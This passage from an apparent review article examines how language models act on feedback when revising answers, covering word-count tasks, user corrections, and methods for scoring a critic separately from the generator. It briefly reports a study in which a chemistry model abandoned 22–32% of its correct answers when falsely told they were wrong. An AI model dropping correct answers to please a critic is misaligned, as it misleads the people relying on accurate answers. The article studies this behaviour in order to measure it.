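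A second experiment supports this reading. Lee and colleagues gave two generators the whole checklist without saying which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, about two-thirds of the way from their scores with self-directed revision to their scores with guided revision. Most of the benefit of guided revision therefore came from knowing what a good answer should contain. When generators received feedback on only half of the checklist items, they fixed those and still struggled with the others.

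### Exact feedback and newer models

Claude 3.7 is an old model, and the closest evidence on later models comes from a study of writing tasks, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The feedback in this study is reliable because a program checks the text against fixed rules and reports every violation, and the same rules determine success. Some tasks require an exact number of words, others require certain words in certain positions, and others combine a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. Each of 19 models wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times.

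Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 99.0%. These two models have almost none of the earlier problem here. Other recent models still have it, with scores of 74.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 69.0% for Qwen3.7 Plus. The lowest score was 17.4%, for Qwen3 1.7B. Counting words is an unusual skill, so these scores may be weak evidence of how well models repair a proof or a program.

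The study best separates the quality of a critique from the reader's ability to use it in a test where several models revised the same drafts with the same kind of feedback. The drafts came from Llama 3.1 8B and had to reach an exact length. Llama succeeded on 76.2% of them, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. The feedback was exact every time, but judging it by these revisions would have produced four very different ratings.

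The best of the four models is also the smallest, so size doesn't explain the differences. Each model misapplies the feedback in a different way. When the report called for cutting up to 10 words or adding up to 20, the typical revision by Qwen3 30B-A3B didn't change the word count.

Here too, models that failed tended to repeat themselves. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Once a model had started repeating itself, Haitong Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation, leaving only the current draft and its report. On exact-length tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new in the next revision by 42.2 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B became 49.2 points more likely to write something new,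 but its final success rate rose by only 5.0 points.

### Corrections from users

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much users' criticism of models' answers helps. A model planted an error in each of 500 answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to hard requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. One kind of error removes a crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users loses the condition that limits it to them, so it deletes every user.

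Two generators then tried to improve the answers, with simulated user feedback and without it. The table shows the percentage of planted errors they fixed:

| Generator | No feedback | "Something is wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

With full feedback, the smaller model, Qwen, gained 31.6 points and the larger, Gemini, gained 9.3. (The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for Qwen, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.) Gemini had only 13.7 points left to gain, and full feedback eliminated 68% of its remaining failures and 62% of Qwen's, so the two models used the feedback about equally well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more, which is true in percentage points.

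Gemini, the larger model, seems to have made better use of 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations than Qwen did. Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, eliminating 63% of its failures, while Qwen's rose from 26% to 53%, eliminating 36%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because an LLM judge decided whether each revision had addressed the feedback, and it agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors but only weakly on the real conversations.

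More detailed feedback doesn't help every generator. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models puzzles and several attempts with feedback. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% in its best condition, which included suggestions. With a different prompt, its success fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well continuing from its saved progress as it did with suggestions.

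### Scoring a critic separately from its reader

Scoring a critic by the revisions that follow is therefore risky, because a good critic can score badly when the generator fails to act on its critiques. To separate the critic's effect from the generator's, an experiment has to pair the same critic with different generators, pair the same generator with different critics, and include a near-perfect critique as an upper bound.

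Suppose two generators each have 100 wrong answers to revise. The table shows how many they fix. The numbers are invented.

| Critique | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| From the critic under test | 30 | 18 |
| Near-perfect | 75 | 20 |

With generator Y, the critic leads to only 18 repairs, but even a near-perfect critique leads to just two more, so a better critic would be wasted on Y. With generator X, the same critic leads to 30 repairs, less than half of what is possible, so a better critic would be well worth having. An experiment that reported only the 18 would wrongly suggest that the critic was the main problem. It could also make a weaker critic look better, because a rival that led to 25 repairs with X would seem to beat the 18, although the first critic led to 30 with X.

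Rewards that depend on revision success have the same weakness, because a critic learns little from a generator that ignores good critiques.

The upper bound should be measured under a rule about what the critique may reveal. If the critique can include the solution, a generator can succeed by copying it, and the bound will be close to 100 for almost any capable model. The difference between *Feedback Friction* and RefineBench suggests how much this choice can matter. If a critic may not give away the answer, its critiques should be compared with near-perfect critiques under the same restriction. The table should also include a fresh attempt without any critique.

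A test of whether generators act on correct criticism should also include false critiques and count the right answers that the generator gives up. Otherwise, a generator that accepts every critique would score well. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that told a chemistry model its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

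The measured benefit of feedback also depends on how the revisions are judged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision with the fix only 54.6% of the time. In the corresponding cases for Qwen3-8B, the figure was 80.9%, probably because the errors a small model misses are easier for a strong judge to see. In mathematics and code, an automatic check can avoid this problem.
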